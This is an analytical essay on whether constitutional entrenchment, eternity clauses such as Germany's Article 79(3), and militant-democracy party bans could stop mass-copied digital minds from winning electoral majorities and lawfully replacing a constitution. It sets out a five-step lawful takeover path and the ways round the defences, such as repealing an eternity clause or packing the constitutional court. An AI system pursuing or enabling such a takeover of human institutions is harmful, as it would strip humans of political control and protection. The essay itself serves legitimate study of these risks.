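# Constitutional entrenchment and militant democracy as barriers to AI electoral majorities

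## Why copied voters raise a constitutional problem, and the four defences

Constitutional entrenchment means making a legal rule harder to change than an ordinary law. Nearly all modern constitutions entrench their own text, usually by requiring a larger majority in parliament, a second vote after an election, or a referendum. Militant democracy is the doctrine that a democracy may restrict the political rights of people who would use those rights to abolish it, for example by banning their party. Both ideas come from human politics. American states wrote the first modern amendment rules in 1776, and the case for militant democracy dates from the 1930s, after fascists took power in Italy and Germany.

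Some philosophers now think human voters might one day need this kind of protection against AI systems or emulated brains. If these systems had the vote and someone could copy them at will, they could outnumber human voters and rewrite the constitution without breaking any law.

No AI system votes in any country today. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says that digital people will by default have no legally protected rights, and that almost nobody has tried to work out what such protections could look like. A digital electorate is therefore hypothetical, and the evidence on how well constitutions withstand large majorities comes from human electorates.

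### What copying changes

A digital mind is a computer system, either an AI or an emulated human brain (a simulation faithful enough to think as the original did), whose mind could ground a claim to rights. Philosophers disagree about what would ground that claim, but most of the debate has centred on subjective experience. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, count only computer systems capable of subjective experience as digital minds, though they chose that definition to keep their survey questions clear and allow that other mental capacities may matter morally too. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, use a different test from the political philosopher John Rawls, who defines a person as anyone with a sense of justice and a conception of the good. They argue that a machine could pass that test without feeling anything, though they do not believe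 that present systems pass it. On their view, a machine could have a claim to the vote even if the question of machine consciousness remained unsettled.

Caviola and Saad asked 67 specialists for forecasts in early 2025. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that digital minds would exist by 2030 and 50% by 2050. The median estimate was also that, within five years of the first digital mind, all digital minds together would have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. Capacity for welfare doesn't tell us how many digital minds there would be, and the survey probably overrepresented people who already took the subject seriously. Still, these are not forecasts of a small minority that grows by a percent or two a year.

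One person, one vote works partly because electorates grow slowly and nobody can manufacture voters. A human takes nine months to gestate and, in most countries, eighteen years to reach voting age, and may then vote against everything the parents stood for. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that software reproduces quickly and exactly wherever there is hardware to run it, and that people will go on building hardware for as long as its output pays for it. Population growth that would take humans centuries could fit into a fraction of one lifetime. The copies would also be mature from the first moment. (A voting age counted in calendar years would shut nearly all of them out, so a law that gave digital minds the vote would presumably have to measure maturity in some other way.)

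Copied voters are a problem both because their numbers can grow and because a copy can inherit its original's politics. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) observe in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that copying an AI whose goals make no reference to itself yields a population with identical motives. The owner of such an AI could gain votes by paying for more copies, without having to persuade voters as a human party does.

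Copied voters raise two worries that seem quite different. Digital citizens might be very numerous and vote for their own interests, which looks like democracy. Or a company, a government or a rich individual might produce voters to order, which looks more like ballot-stuffing. A rule that limits what majorities can do works the same way in either case, because it doesn't depend on where the votes came from.

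Even counting the voters could be hard. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar imagine artificial persons that split into any number of duplicates and later merge, so one mind could become a thousand on election day and one again afterwards. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the original. If it is the same person, a thousand copies might deserve one vote between them, at least until their lives diverge.

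### The argument from democratic principle

Shulman and Bostrom start from principles that most democrats already accept: political equality, freedom to reproduce, and public benefits that do not discriminate. They add that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. If digital minds with a status equal to ours then multiplied into an enormous supermajority, democratic principles would entitle them to political control, "including control over transfer payments and the system of property rights". The argument does not assume that the machines are hostile.

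Property matters so much because digital minds would probably be cheap to keep alive. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a universal basic income, which many people propose as an answer to unemployment caused by AI. If a fixed budget is divided equally among a fast-growing population, the payment falls below what a human needs to survive while a digital mind can still live on it. Dividing the money according to how much each recipient benefits is no better for humans, since the sum that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind alive for a year. An even-handed budget could therefore ruin humans even if nobody wished them harm.

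One reply is that humans may favour their own kind, much as states favour their own citizens over poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom take this seriously but warn that people have used similar reasoning to justify the oppression of many human groups. They also doubt that the argument would exclude the right beings, because a digital mind working as an administrator or a personal assistant may have closer ties to a community than a human stranger on the other side of the world.

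By 2023 Bostrom and Shulman had argued that once someone can mass-produce minds that are sure to support a given cause, a society has to either change the rule of equal votes or control the creation of such minds. It could change the rule, for example, by making anyone who makes copies share one vote with them.

That choice seems to leave out another option, which is to keep equal votes, leave the birth rate of digital minds alone, and restrict what any majority may do once it has won. Shulman and Bostrom come close to this when they describe the practical problem of finding institutions that will protect humans indefinitely after humans are outnumbered and outpaced. They suggest creating digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement. Constitutional lawyers have worked on a version of the same problem for 250 years, but without being able to design what voters want.

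### The lawful path in five steps

The route from today's electorates to a constitution written by a digital majority has five steps.

1. Enfranchisement: human voters, their representatives or a court give digital minds the vote.
2. Growth: the digital electorate multiplies until it rivals the human one.
3. A simple majority: digital voters elect a government that can pass ordinary laws.
4. An amending majority: they reach the larger share that the constitution requires for changing its text.
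5. A new constitution: they replace the old one altogether.

Digital minds may never be given the vote. Caviola and Saad's median respondent expected only 30% of citizens to favour civil rights for digital minds ten years after the first one appears, and just one respondent in ten expected a majority to favour them. But there is a reasonable moral case for giving them the vote. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) makes it using Emma, an imagined AI with roughly the mental capacities of an adult human, who has no say in the laws she lives under and whose makers keep her from even forming political views. Denying her the vote plausibly wrongs her, because rational agents have an interest in shaping the arrangements that govern them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar hold that artificial persons would be entitled to full political enfranchisement, though they think these persons' other rights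 would need rethinking. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the opposing concern that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people legitimate power.

The third step already lets a majority change a great deal, because taxes, benefits and much of property law are ordinary legislation in most countries and can be changed without a constitutional amendment. The fourth step may also be closer to the third than it looks. A bloc as large as the whole human electorate has half the votes, and if it doubled once more it would have two thirds. But real amendment rules are often more complicated than a single threshold, and digital voters would not necessarily vote as a bloc.

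### Where the four defences act

A ban on anti-democratic parties acts before the third step. It keeps a party out of elections, or out of parliament, so its supporters cannot use their numbers to form a government.

Supermajority and delay rules stand between the third step and the fourth. A supermajority rule requires more than a simple majority, such as two thirds of the votes, to amend the constitution. A delay rule requires a waiting period or an election between two votes on the same amendment. Both are as old as modern constitutions. In 1776, Delaware required enlarged majorities for amendments, and Maryland required its assembly to publish an amendment at least three months before an election and pass it again afterwards. The delay gives voters a chance to reconsider and vote out the amendment's sponsors. It assumes that the electorate stays roughly the same in the meantime.

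Eternity clauses act at the fourth step. They forbid any amendment of certain principles, however large the majority. They have become more common. Roznai (2017), in *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability*, counts them in 17% of constitutions adopted between 1789 and 1944, 27% of those adopted from 1945 to 1988, and 53% of those adopted from 1989 to 2013.

Review of amendments comes just after the fourth step, when a court annuls an amendment that has already passed. Roznai lists India, the Czech Republic, Turkey and Brazil among the countries where courts may do this. An eternity clause depends on the majority's self-restraint if no court enforces it, but a court can annul amendments without an eternity clause if its judges find limits implied in the constitution as a whole. The weakness of this defence is that, in many countries, whoever appoints the judges answers to the winners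 of the third step.

None of the four defences addresses enfranchisement or growth. Whether any of them can stop the fifth step depends on what kind of power makes a constitution.

### Amending power and constituent power

Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès, a clergyman and pamphleteer of the French Revolution, distinguished constituent power, which makes a constitution, from constituted power, which the constitution creates. He ascribed constituent power to the nation, which in his view no earlier constitution could bind. Legislatures and courts have only constituted power, within the limits that the constitution sets. The power to amend the constitution does not fit well into either category. It can remake the legislature and the courts, so it seems to stand above them, but it exists only because the constitution grants it and sets a procedure for using it.

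Roznai's solution is to treat the power to amend a constitution as delegated. The people who make the constitution are the principal, and whoever may amend it is their agent, with a trustee's duty to respect the terms of the trust. An eternity clause is one of those terms. Roznai also argues that even without such a clause, the agent may not destroy the constitution or its basic principles, because that would be replacing it rather than amending it. The German jurist Carl Schmitt had similarly argued that no amendment could turn a democracy into a monarchy or abolish the right to vote.

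Many constitutional thinkers disagree, especially in the United States, where the prevailing view is that the people exercise their own highest power when they amend the constitution. If so, it is hard to see why an earlier generation's decision should override a later one's. Others accept that the power to amend is delegated but ask why the people could not have delegated all of their power. Roznai answers that an agent is never the equal of the principal. His answer is more convincing where a parliament amends alone than where voters approve the change.

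On Roznai's account, an eternity clause binds the agent but cannot bind the principal; it "invites" the constituent power to return. Digital minds with the vote would be part of the people and, in time, the majority. If they were blocked at the fourth step, they could claim to be the constituent power and go straight to the fifth. Humans might answer that the people who made the constitution were human, but that would take back the equality they conceded by extending the vote.

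It also matters who wrote the clause. Roznai argues that only the constituent power can limit the amending power, so a later amendment can undo one that was declared permanent. His example is the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress proposed in 1861 to bar itself from ever abolishing slavery. If he is right, humans who amended their constitution to protect themselves shortly before enfranchising digital minds would get much weaker protection than a clause in the original text would give.

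Most eternity clauses also do not protect themselves, so a majority can repeal the clause first and then change the principle it protected. Roznai regards this as a fraud on the constitution and would read every such clause as implicitly protecting itself. In 1989 Portugal amended its list of unamendable principles to remove collective ownership of the means of production, and nobody asked the court to review the change. Drafters can close this gap by stating that the clause itself cannot be amended.

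### Loewenstein's case for militant democracy

Karl Loewenstein, a legal scholar at Amherst College in Massachusetts, wrote *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* (1937) with the collapse of Germany's Weimar Republic in mind. He regarded fascism as a technique for taking power, with very few ideas behind it. The technique worked only in democracies, because it relied on free speech, free assembly and seats in parliament. Fascists had learned that coups were risky, so they sought power through "studious legality" while their private armies intimidated everyone else.

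The Weimar Republic's defences were weak and came late. Hostile courts undermined its 1922 law against subversion, and a national ban on political uniforms lasted less than two months in 1932. Loewenstein noted that after the elections of September 1930, no constitutional amendment could pass without support from the parties it was aimed at. A democracy that waits until its opponents hold a blocking minority has lost the chance to strengthen its constitution. He concluded that democracy "must become militant", even if that meant violating fundamental principles for a time.

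In the sequel, *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II*, Loewenstein (1937) sorts Europe's anti-fascist laws into fourteen groups, among them bans on party militias, limits on the press and special political police. He considered outright bans on subversive movements the most comprehensive and effective measure. His own examples only partly support this. Finland used the same laws first against its communists and then against its far right, and stayed a democracy. Czechoslovakia banned its German Nazi party in 1933, but the party's followers regrouped under another name and won more votes than any other party in May 1935. Estonia, which he praised for preserving democracy by undemocratic methods, had by then become a one-party state. Loewenstein openly recommended an "authoritarian" form of democracy for the emergency, and Croce (2024), in *Democracy constrained or militant*, argues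 that his model is a kind of conservatism that can damage democracy.

Two of Loewenstein's premises would fit a digital electorate poorly. He observed that most people in the democracies he surveyed were still averse to fascism, so his measures protected a majority against a determined minority. They also relied on the government to enforce them, and once digital voters have won the third step, they control the government. A ban would have to come earlier, while they were still few, which fits Loewenstein's view that the countries that delayed their laws had the hardest time.

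Loewenstein's other premise is that the banned party means to abolish democracy. But a digital party could promise and hold free elections every four years, and use its majority to redistribute land and money to its voters, as many respectable human parties have done. His argument gives no reason to ban a party that does this.

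## Germany's eternity clause, Article 79(3)

An eternity clause applies to every amendment, whoever proposes it, so it might restrain even a party that the state has no good reason to ban. The best-known example is Article 79(3) of the Basic Law, Germany's 1949 constitution. Its drafters were thinking of the Reichstag's vote to pass the Enabling Act in 1933.

### The Enabling Act

In March 1933 Adolf Hitler's coalition of Nazis and conservative nationalists held about 52% of the seats in the Reichstag, the German parliament. That was enough to pass ordinary laws, but Hitler wanted the cabinet to make laws on its own, including laws that departed from the constitution. This required two thirds of the votes, with two thirds of the deputies present. Even after the government annulled the 81 Communist seats under an emergency decree, Hitler was 31 votes short, according to German History in Documents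 and Images' *Ermächtigungsgesetz (23. März 1933)*. He got the votes from the Catholic Centre Party by promising to respect the churches, the states and basic rights. On 23 March, with stormtroopers massed around the building, the deputies passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94, with only the Social Democrats voting against it.

The Bundestag, today's parliament, notes in *Das „Ermächtigungsgesetz“ vom 23. März 1933* that the act would have reached two thirds even if the excluded Communists had voted, though it adds that the legality of the procedure is still disputed. The 444 votes in favour were almost 69% of the full house of 647. The two-thirds rule failed because parties that could have blocked the act voted for it, under threat and in return for promises that Hitler mostly broke.

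The act was due to expire after four years, but the regime renewed it three times. It also barred the cabinet from interfering with the institutions of the Reichstag and the Reichsrat, the chamber of the states, but the cabinet abolished the Reichsrat in February 1934.

Gerhard Anschütz, the leading commentator on the Weimar constitution, had taught that a two-thirds majority could change anything in it. The Parliamentary Council, which drafted the Basic Law in 1948 and 1949, rejected that view. *Resilience lite* (Böckenförde 2024) lists some of the council's other defences, among them the power to ban parties and the forfeiture of basic rights by people who use them against democracy. The council also created a strong constitutional court and required every amendment to change the constitution's wording openly, because Weimar parliaments had often passed laws that contradicted the constitution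 without changing its text. Council members wanted an eternity clause to ensure that nobody could again present a revolution as legal, though they didn't expect it to stop one.

### What Article 79 protects

Article 79(2) requires amendments to win two thirds of the members of the Bundestag and two thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, where the governments of the sixteen German states (Länder) sit. It requires no referendum, waiting period or election between votes, so an amendment can pass quickly. After the election of February 2025, the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats agreed on 4 March to loosen the constitution's limits on public debt, as the law firm Noerr reports in *Federal Constitutional Court dismisses summary motions against resolution by 20th Bundestag*. They put the amendment to the outgoing Bundestag because they and the Greens would fall short of two thirds in the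 new one. The Constitutional Court refused to halt the vote, and the Bundesrat approved the amendment on 21 March, seventeen days after the agreement, according to the date in Noerr's *Bundestag approves exemption from the debt brake for defence spending*.

Article 79(3) then forbids any amendment that affects:

- the division of the federation into Länder;
- the participation of the Länder, in principle, in federal legislation;
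- the principles of Article 1, which are human dignity, human rights and the binding force of the basic rights;
- the principles of Article 20, which include democracy, the rule of law, the welfare state and the rule that all state authority comes from the people.

Article 79(3) protects the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Most of the basic rights, including property, free speech and the privacy of the home, are in the articles between those two, which parliament may amend. The Federal Constitutional Court has described human dignity as the only basic right that the clause protects, so the others are permanently protected only as far as dignity or the principles of Article 20 require. The clause also protects federalism, but individual states may merge with their neighbours.

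Article 79(3) is also an original part of the constitution, so Roznai's objection that an amending majority cannot make its own additions permanent does not apply to it. By the same reasoning, most German commentators hold that the eternity clause does not cover the right to resist, which parliament added to Article 20 in 1968. But no referendum ever approved the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949). The Parliamentary Council adopted it on 8 May, and the parliaments of more than two thirds of the Länder ratified it later that month. A future majority that wanted to claim constituent power could point out that the voters of 1949 never exercised it directly.

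### How the Court has used the clause

The first big test of Article 79(3) was a change to Article 10, which protects private mail and telephone calls. In 1968 parliament amended Article 10 to let the state monitor people without telling them and to have a body appointed by parliament, instead of the courts, review the surveillance. On 15 December 1970 the Constitutional Court upheld the amendment by five votes to three. The majority held that Article 79(3) forbids parliament to abandon the protected principles but lets it modify them in special cases for good reasons. The majority also read into the amendment a duty to inform people afterwards, once this could no longer harm the investigation. The accompanying statute contained no such duty, and the Court annulled it to that extent, as the European Court of Human Rights recounts in *Klass and Others v. Germany*.

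Geller, Schlabrendorff and Rupp (1970), in their *Dissenting Opinion*, replied that the amendment's wording was clear and ruled out the reading the majority had used to save it. They would have declared the amendment void. According to the Berlin weekly Jungle World, this was the first time judges of the Court had used their new right to publish a dissent. Schlabrendorff had taken part in the July 1944 plot to kill Hitler and was among the few conspirators to survive.

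The same disagreement returned a generation later, after parliament amended Article 13 in 1998 to let the police bug the homes of people suspected of very serious crimes, normally with a warrant from three judges. In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 March 2004* (2004), the majority held that dignity absolutely protects a core of private life, including intimate talk at home with family and close friends, and that no public interest can justify listening to it. The majority upheld the amendment by reading it as authorising only laws that respect this core. Much of the statute on bugging did not protect this core adequately, and parliament had until June 2005 to fix it.

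Two of the eight judges, Renate Jaeger and Christine Hohmann-Dennhardt, thought the amendment itself was void. They argued that the police can't know whether a conversation is intimate until they have listened to it. More generally, they argued that a court must read an amendment literally and test it against the protected principles, since an interpretation that makes every amendment acceptable leaves Article 79(3) without effect. They wanted the clause to guard against gradual erosion of the constitution, and feared that it was already too late to "resist the beginnings".

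In 1991, between those two cases, the Court upheld an amendment made during German reunification that ruled out returning land seized in the Soviet zone between 1945 and 1949.

In its Lisbon judgment of 30 June 2009, the Court approved a treaty that gave the European Union more powers, but ruled that parliament needed a larger say in how Germany used it. The Court also said that Article 79(3) bars parliament from making Germany a member state of a European federation by amendment, because parliament has no mandate to give away the constitution's identity. Only the German people could take that step, by adopting a new constitution. The Court added that the right to take part in public authority freely and equally is rooted in human dignity, and that no amendment can remove it. Garlicki and Roznai, in their *Introduction* to a collection on unamendable rules in Europe, caution that cases of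 this kind are weak evidence about amendments, because EU treaties do not have the rank of a constitution and courts are therefore freer to review them.

The Court has never annulled an amendment under Article 79(3), although parliament has amended the Basic Law more than sixty times. Garlicki and Roznai summarise work by the legal scholar Ali Acar, who found the same in other democracies without serious problems, where courts either refuse to review the substance of amendments or uphold them after review. The German record may be a sign of success, since parliament's lawyers check drafts against the clause and presumably drop the ones that would fail, but nobody can count amendments that were never proposed. Every amendment has come from parties that accept the constitution, and no hostile party or coalition of the kind the drafters feared has held two thirds of both chambers since 1949.

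### Two ways round the clause

Like most eternity clauses, Article 79(3) does not expressly protect itself, so a two-thirds majority could try to delete it before changing what it covers. Roznai (2014) accepts that majorities can, in practice, amend clauses of this kind.

Portugal is the standard example. The 1976 constitution, written after a left-wing revolution, required future parliaments to respect the collective ownership of the main means of production in any revision. Under another article, the nationalisations that followed the revolution were irreversible. By the late 1980s Portugal had joined the European Community, and its two largest parties wanted to privatise state companies. Together they had the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution, and in 1989 they used a single revision to rewrite the list of protected principles and remove the ban on privatisation.

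In Portugal, a broad, democratic majority overrode an eternity clause protecting an economic principle that most voters no longer supported. Few people regret the outcome, which makes it an awkward precedent, because a digital majority that wanted to change property law could describe itself in the same terms. Most German scholars share Roznai's view that an eternity clause implicitly protects itself from amendment, and the Constitutional Court would probably agree, at least with its present judges.

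The Basic Law itself contains the other route. West Germans regarded the document as provisional and hoped to replace it when the country reunited, as German History in Documents and Images explains. Article 146 therefore provides that the Basic Law lapses on the day a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect. At reunification in 1990, East Germany joined under the existing constitution, and parliament kept Article 146 in revised form.

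Article 146 does not specify a majority or a procedure. Some lawyers think parliament would first have to amend the Basic Law to organise such a vote, while others think an ordinary law would do. They also disagree about whether the new constitution would have to respect the principles in Article 79(3). In the Lisbon judgment, the Court raised the possibility that dignity, freedom and equality bind even the people when they make a new constitution, but expressly left the question undecided. If the people are not bound, a simple majority of voters in a referendum might be able to make changes that a two-thirds majority in both chambers of parliament cannot. For a digital electorate, this would make the fifth step easier than the fourth.

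### Who "the people" are

Article 146 and the principle in Article 20 that state authority comes from the people both depend on who belongs to the German people. In 1989 the states of Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein gave some foreign residents the vote in local elections. On 31 October 1990 the Court struck down both laws. According to a summary by the Bremische Bürgerschaft, the parliament of the state of Bremen, the Court reasoned that under Article 20 the people of the Federal Republic hold state authority. In the Court's view, these people are the Germans at every level of government, which in practice means German citizens.

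The Court accepted that, in a democracy, voters should be largely the same people as those who live permanently under the state's laws. It told parliament to pursue that aim by making citizenship easier to get. It also said its ruling left room for a constitutional amendment giving citizens of other European Community countries a local vote. Parliament passed one in 1992, and EU citizens are still the only foreigners who can vote in German local elections, according to bpb's *The persistence of debates on voting rights for foreign residents in Germany*. Bremen, where about 9% of residents at the end of 2011 were foreigners from outside the EU, tried to go further, but its constitutional court blocked the plan in 2014, following the Court's 1990 reasoning.

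Under this case law, a German state could not add digital residents to its electoral roll unless they first became citizens. But the rules on citizenship are mostly ordinary legislation, which a simple majority can change and has changed repeatedly. The Basic Law therefore restricts changes to the constitution much more tightly than it restricts who may become a voter. The Court could close this gap by ruling that only humans can belong to a people, but its 1990 judgment concerned Danes and Turks and does not settle the matter. The Court also did not decide whether an amendment could give non-citizens the vote in national elections, and commentators disagree about this.

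### Whether dignity is only for humans

Article 1 protects the dignity of the human being (*die Würde des Menschen*), which on a plain reading excludes machines, though the Federal Constitutional Court's explanations are less clear. In the 2004 judgment, the Court wrote that the state violates dignity if it calls into question a person's "quality as a conscious subject", which a conscious AI might also have. But in the next sentence it spoke of the value accorded to "all human beings as such". Its 1975 judgment on abortion had held that human life has dignity wherever it exists, whether or not its bearer is aware of it. So a being can have dignity without being conscious, but it doesn't follow that a conscious being can lack dignity because it isn't human. Nobody has asked the Court to decide that question. An emulated brain would have a better case than an AI, since it would remember being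 a person with undisputed dignity.

If the Court excluded digital minds, humans would keep some protection even after losing control of parliament. In 2010 the Court derived from human dignity and the welfare-state principle a right to the minimum a person needs to live and take some part in society. Parliament has some discretion over the amount, but it can't let it fall below what a human needs to survive. That would block the outcome Shulman and Bostrom worry about, in which an equal basic income shrinks until humans cannot live on it.

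If the Court included digital minds, Article 79(3) would protect them too. The Lisbon judgment held that equal participation in public authority is rooted in dignity, and no amendment may take it away. An amendment that made all copies of a mind share one vote, as Bostrom and Shulman have proposed, might then be unconstitutional, unless the Court accepted that the copies were one person. An amendment that reserved half the seats in the Bundestag for humans might be unconstitutional too. Article 79(3) could therefore prevent humans from adopting such protections after digital minds had gained the vote.

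An AI majority could do a great deal without violating Article 79(3). It could raise taxes on land, spend the revenue on computing power and amend the property guarantee, as long as it kept holding elections and left humans enough to live on.

### Protecting the Court

All of this depends on the judges remaining independent. Until recently an ordinary law set the number of judges, their terms and the Court's internal structure. In 2019 the journalist Maximilian Steinbeis described how a fictional chancellor could exploit this by adding a third senate (a panel of judges) to the Court's existing two, filling it with allies and sending it every case against the government. The story was plausible because a governing party in Poland had recently taken over the constitutional court with laws that were at least formally valid.

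On 19 December 2024 the Bundestag voted 600 to 69 to move the main rules on the Federal Constitutional Court into the Basic Law, and the Bundesrat agreed a day later. The German Interior Ministry's *It must not be possible for the rule of law* (2024) presents the change as protection against sabotage from within. As Hamenstädt explains in *Strengthening the Resilience of the German Federal Constitutional Court*, the constitution now fixes two senates of eight judges each, a single twelve-year term and a retirement age of 68. It also makes the Court's decisions binding on all other state bodies. The parties acted early, as Loewenstein had advised democracies to do in 1937, because an election was two months away and they feared that opponents might win the third of the seats needed to block any later amendment.

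Parliament left the rule that Constitutional Court judges need a two-thirds majority to be elected in an ordinary law and did not add it to the constitution. The Bundestag and the Bundesrat each elect half the judges, and reaching two thirds of the votes in either chamber usually requires several parties to agree on a candidate. Putting the rule in the constitution would also have carried a risk, since a hostile party with just over a third of the seats could then have blocked every appointment, and nobody could have changed the rule without its consent. Parliament instead passed a law that lets the other chamber fill a seat if the first fails to elect anybody within three months of receiving the Court's own nominations. Böckenförde reports that the states' justice ministers proposed giving the Bundesrat a veto over changes to the law on the Court, but the parties in the Bundestag did not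 take this up. In his view, such legal protections can slow down a majority that is set on dismantling democratic institutions but can't hold it off indefinitely.

A simple majority in the Bundestag could therefore still lower the threshold for electing judges and choose its own candidates as seats fell vacant. The Bundestag elects four of the eight judges in each senate. Four loyal judges would be enough to save an amendment from annulment, because under the law on the Court the judges cannot find a breach of the constitution if their vote is tied. With twelve-year terms, one of those four seats falls vacant about every three years on average.

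## Party bans in Germany and Turkey

The law on Germany's Federal Constitutional Court requires two thirds of a senate's members for any decision against a party in a ban case, so six of the eight judges have to agree and three can block a ban. The drafters of the Basic Law had seen the Nazi government suppress its rivals by its own decision, so they let politicians ask for a ban but left the ruling to the Court.

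### Article 21 of the Basic Law

Article 21 guarantees the freedom to found a party. Its second paragraph makes an exception for any party whose goals, or whose supporters' conduct, show that it wants to weaken or do away with the "free democratic basic order", or that it threatens the survival of the West German state, now the reunited Germany. The Bundestag, the Bundesrat and the federal government may each ask the Court to ban such a party, but the prevailing view is that they are not obliged to. A state government may request a ban only if the party operates solely in that state.

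The German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2015), explains that no authority may penalise a party for being unconstitutional until the Court has ruled. In the meantime, the party can campaign and sit in parliament with the same rights as its rivals. If it loses the case, the Court dissolves it, forbids anyone to create a replacement and can confiscate its assets.

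### The bans of 1952 and 1956

The Court has banned two parties, both in its first five years. Former Nazis founded the Socialist Reich Party (SRP) in October 1949, and in May 1951 it won 11.0% of the vote in Lower Saxony. The federal government applied to ban the SRP that November. Three days later, according to *Die Sozialistische Reichspartei* (2007), it applied to ban the Communist Party of Germany (KPD), to show that it would fight left-wing extremists too.

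The SRP case took eleven months. In its statement on the judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court (1952) said that modern revolutionaries commit many small hostile acts that look legal one by one, and hide their aims behind a vague programme and declarations of loyalty. The judges therefore paid less attention to the SRP's programme than to its seized letters, which showed that it recruited its officials from among old Nazis and appointed most of them from above. The party had destroyed a great deal of evidence before the searches began. Its leaders tried to dissolve it before the judgment, but the judges declared the dissolution void because a few officials had decided on it alone.

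The Court then removed all the SRP's deputies from their seats and did not allow them to be replaced. No law provided for this, so the judges derived it from the purpose of Article 21, reasoning that a ban would achieve little if the party's deputies stayed in parliament.

The KPD case lasted almost five years. The party had won 5.7% of the vote in 1949, which gave it 15 of the 402 seats in the Bundestag, but it fell to 2.2% in 1953 and lost them all. The Court banned it on 17 August 1956. It held that a party must not only reject the constitution's principles but also have what the Humanistische Union's *Parteiverbote in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2012) summarises as an aggressive, combative approach to the existing order. It also held that a party could be unconstitutional even if it had no chance of success in the foreseeable future.

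Neither party recovered after its ban. The German Reich Party, which competed for the SRP's voters, won 1.1% in 1953. Communists founded a new party in 1968, and the authorities tolerated it, but it never came close to winning seats in the Bundestag. The bans may not explain these failures, because West Germany's economy was booming and the KPD had lost more than half its share of the vote before the judges ruled.

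### The NPD and the prospect of success

The next target was the National Democratic Party of Germany (NPD), a far-right party founded in 1964. It narrowly missed entering the Bundestag in 1969, with 4.3% of the vote, and then held no seat in any state or federal parliament for 35 years. In 2001 the government, the Bundestag and the Bundesrat all applied to ban it.

The case collapsed because the intelligence services had paid informants in the party's leadership (Theil 2017, *A Vote of Confidence for the German Democratic Order*). This made it hard to tell whether the statements in evidence came from the party or the state. Three judges thought this defect could not be repaired, while four wanted to continue. Continuing would have been a decision against the NPD, which required six votes, so the minority of three ended the case on 18 March 2003.

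The NPD then had its best decade since the 1960s, winning 9.2% in Saxony in 2004 and 7.3% in Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania in 2006. The Bundesrat applied for a ban again in December 2013, this time alone, after the states had withdrawn their informants. The party had lost its last seats in the state parliaments by the time the Court ruled on 17 January 2017.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017) called a party ban the state's "sharpest weapon, albeit a double-edged one", and set out when the state may use it. It narrowed the free democratic basic order to three essentials: human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. To be banned, a party must aim to abolish or noticeably threaten at least one of these, and must work actively and systematically towards that aim, since the law does not ban opinions. There must also be specific and weighty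 indications that the party could succeed.

The NPD met every condition except the last. It wanted a state for an ethnically defined people, in which everyone else would lose most of their rights, and the Court held that this violated human dignity and democracy. But it had won 1.3% of the vote in 2013 and had fewer than 6,000 members, and no other party in the state or federal parliaments would form a coalition with it. The judges expressly abandoned the rule from the KPD case that a party's chances do not matter (Federal Constitutional Court, *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany*, 2017). They rejected the application unanimously.

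The Court calls the new condition "potentiality". It requires less than a concrete danger, and even a party without votes can meet it by using violence or creating an atmosphere of fear that keeps people out of politics. The NPD dominated one tiny village, Jamel, but the judges treated that as a special case.

Parliament responded within months by amending Article 21 to let the Court cut off a party's public funding. The legal scholars Molier and Rijpkema examine the potentiality condition as part of a new approach to militant democracy in their commentary on the judgment, *Germany's New Militant Democracy Regime* (2018). The two houses and the government applied for the new sanction in 2019, and on 23 January 2024 the Court excluded the party, by then renamed Die Heimat, from state funding for six years. The Court had never used this power before, according to DW's *Top German court strips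 financing of extreme-right party*.

The party's prospects made no difference this time. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *The party Die Heimat (previously NPD) is excluded from state funding* (2024), a party can be excluded if it works towards abolishing the basic order in a significant and planned way. The exclusion had little practical effect, because the party had won only 0.1% of the vote in 2021 and had already lost its entitlement to the money.

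The funding case also tested the eternity clause, Article 79(3), because the new sanction came from a constitutional amendment that treated parties unequally. The Court upheld the amendment, reasoning that the clause protects equal opportunities only for parties that respect fundamental democratic principles, and so does not conflict with militant democracy.

| Case | Length | Party's vote share | Result |
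|---|---|---|---|
| SRP, 1951–1952 | 11 months | 11.0% in Lower Saxony, 1951 | Ban |
| KPD, 1951–1956 | 4 years 9 months | 5.7% in 1949; 2.2% in 1953 | Ban |
| NPD, 2001–2003 | about 2 years | 0.4% in 2002 | Discontinued |
| NPD, 2013–2017 | 3 years 1 month | 1.3% in 2013 | Application rejected |
| Die Heimat, 2019–2024 | about 4½ years | 0.1% in 2021 | No state funding for six years |

The potentiality condition protects small parties from a state that finds them merely repulsive, but it also makes the timing of an application difficult. While a party is small, the Court may not ban it. Once it is large enough to ban, it has millions of voters, dozens of deputies and perhaps a state government, and its opponents look as if they want to win by removing a competitor. There is presumably a period in between, but the applicants have to recognise it in advance, because a case takes years. (A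 party whose voters could be copied might pass through that period before the first hearing.)

### The dispute over the AfD

Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party founded in 2013, is well past that period. It won 20.8% of the vote in the February 2025 federal election and holds 151 of the 630 seats in the Bundestag. On 6 September 2026, it won 43.8% in Saxony-Anhalt's state election, which had a record turnout. This was more than double its result five years earlier and gave it 39 of the 83 seats in the state parliament. The Christian Democrats, who had governed the state, came second with 17.2%.

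According to Kissmann (2026), the AfD is three votes short of a majority in Saxony-Anhalt's parliament. The parliament plans to elect a minister-president on 8 December. The AfD's candidate, Ulrich Siegmund, would be the first member of the party to lead a German state, but Deutschlandfunk's *So läuft die Ministerpräsidentenwahl in Sachsen-Anhalt ab* (2026) calls it doubtful that he will get the absolute majority he needs in the first two ballots. If he takes office, his government will cast Saxony-Anhalt's four votes in the Bundesrat, one of the three bodies that can apply for a party ban.

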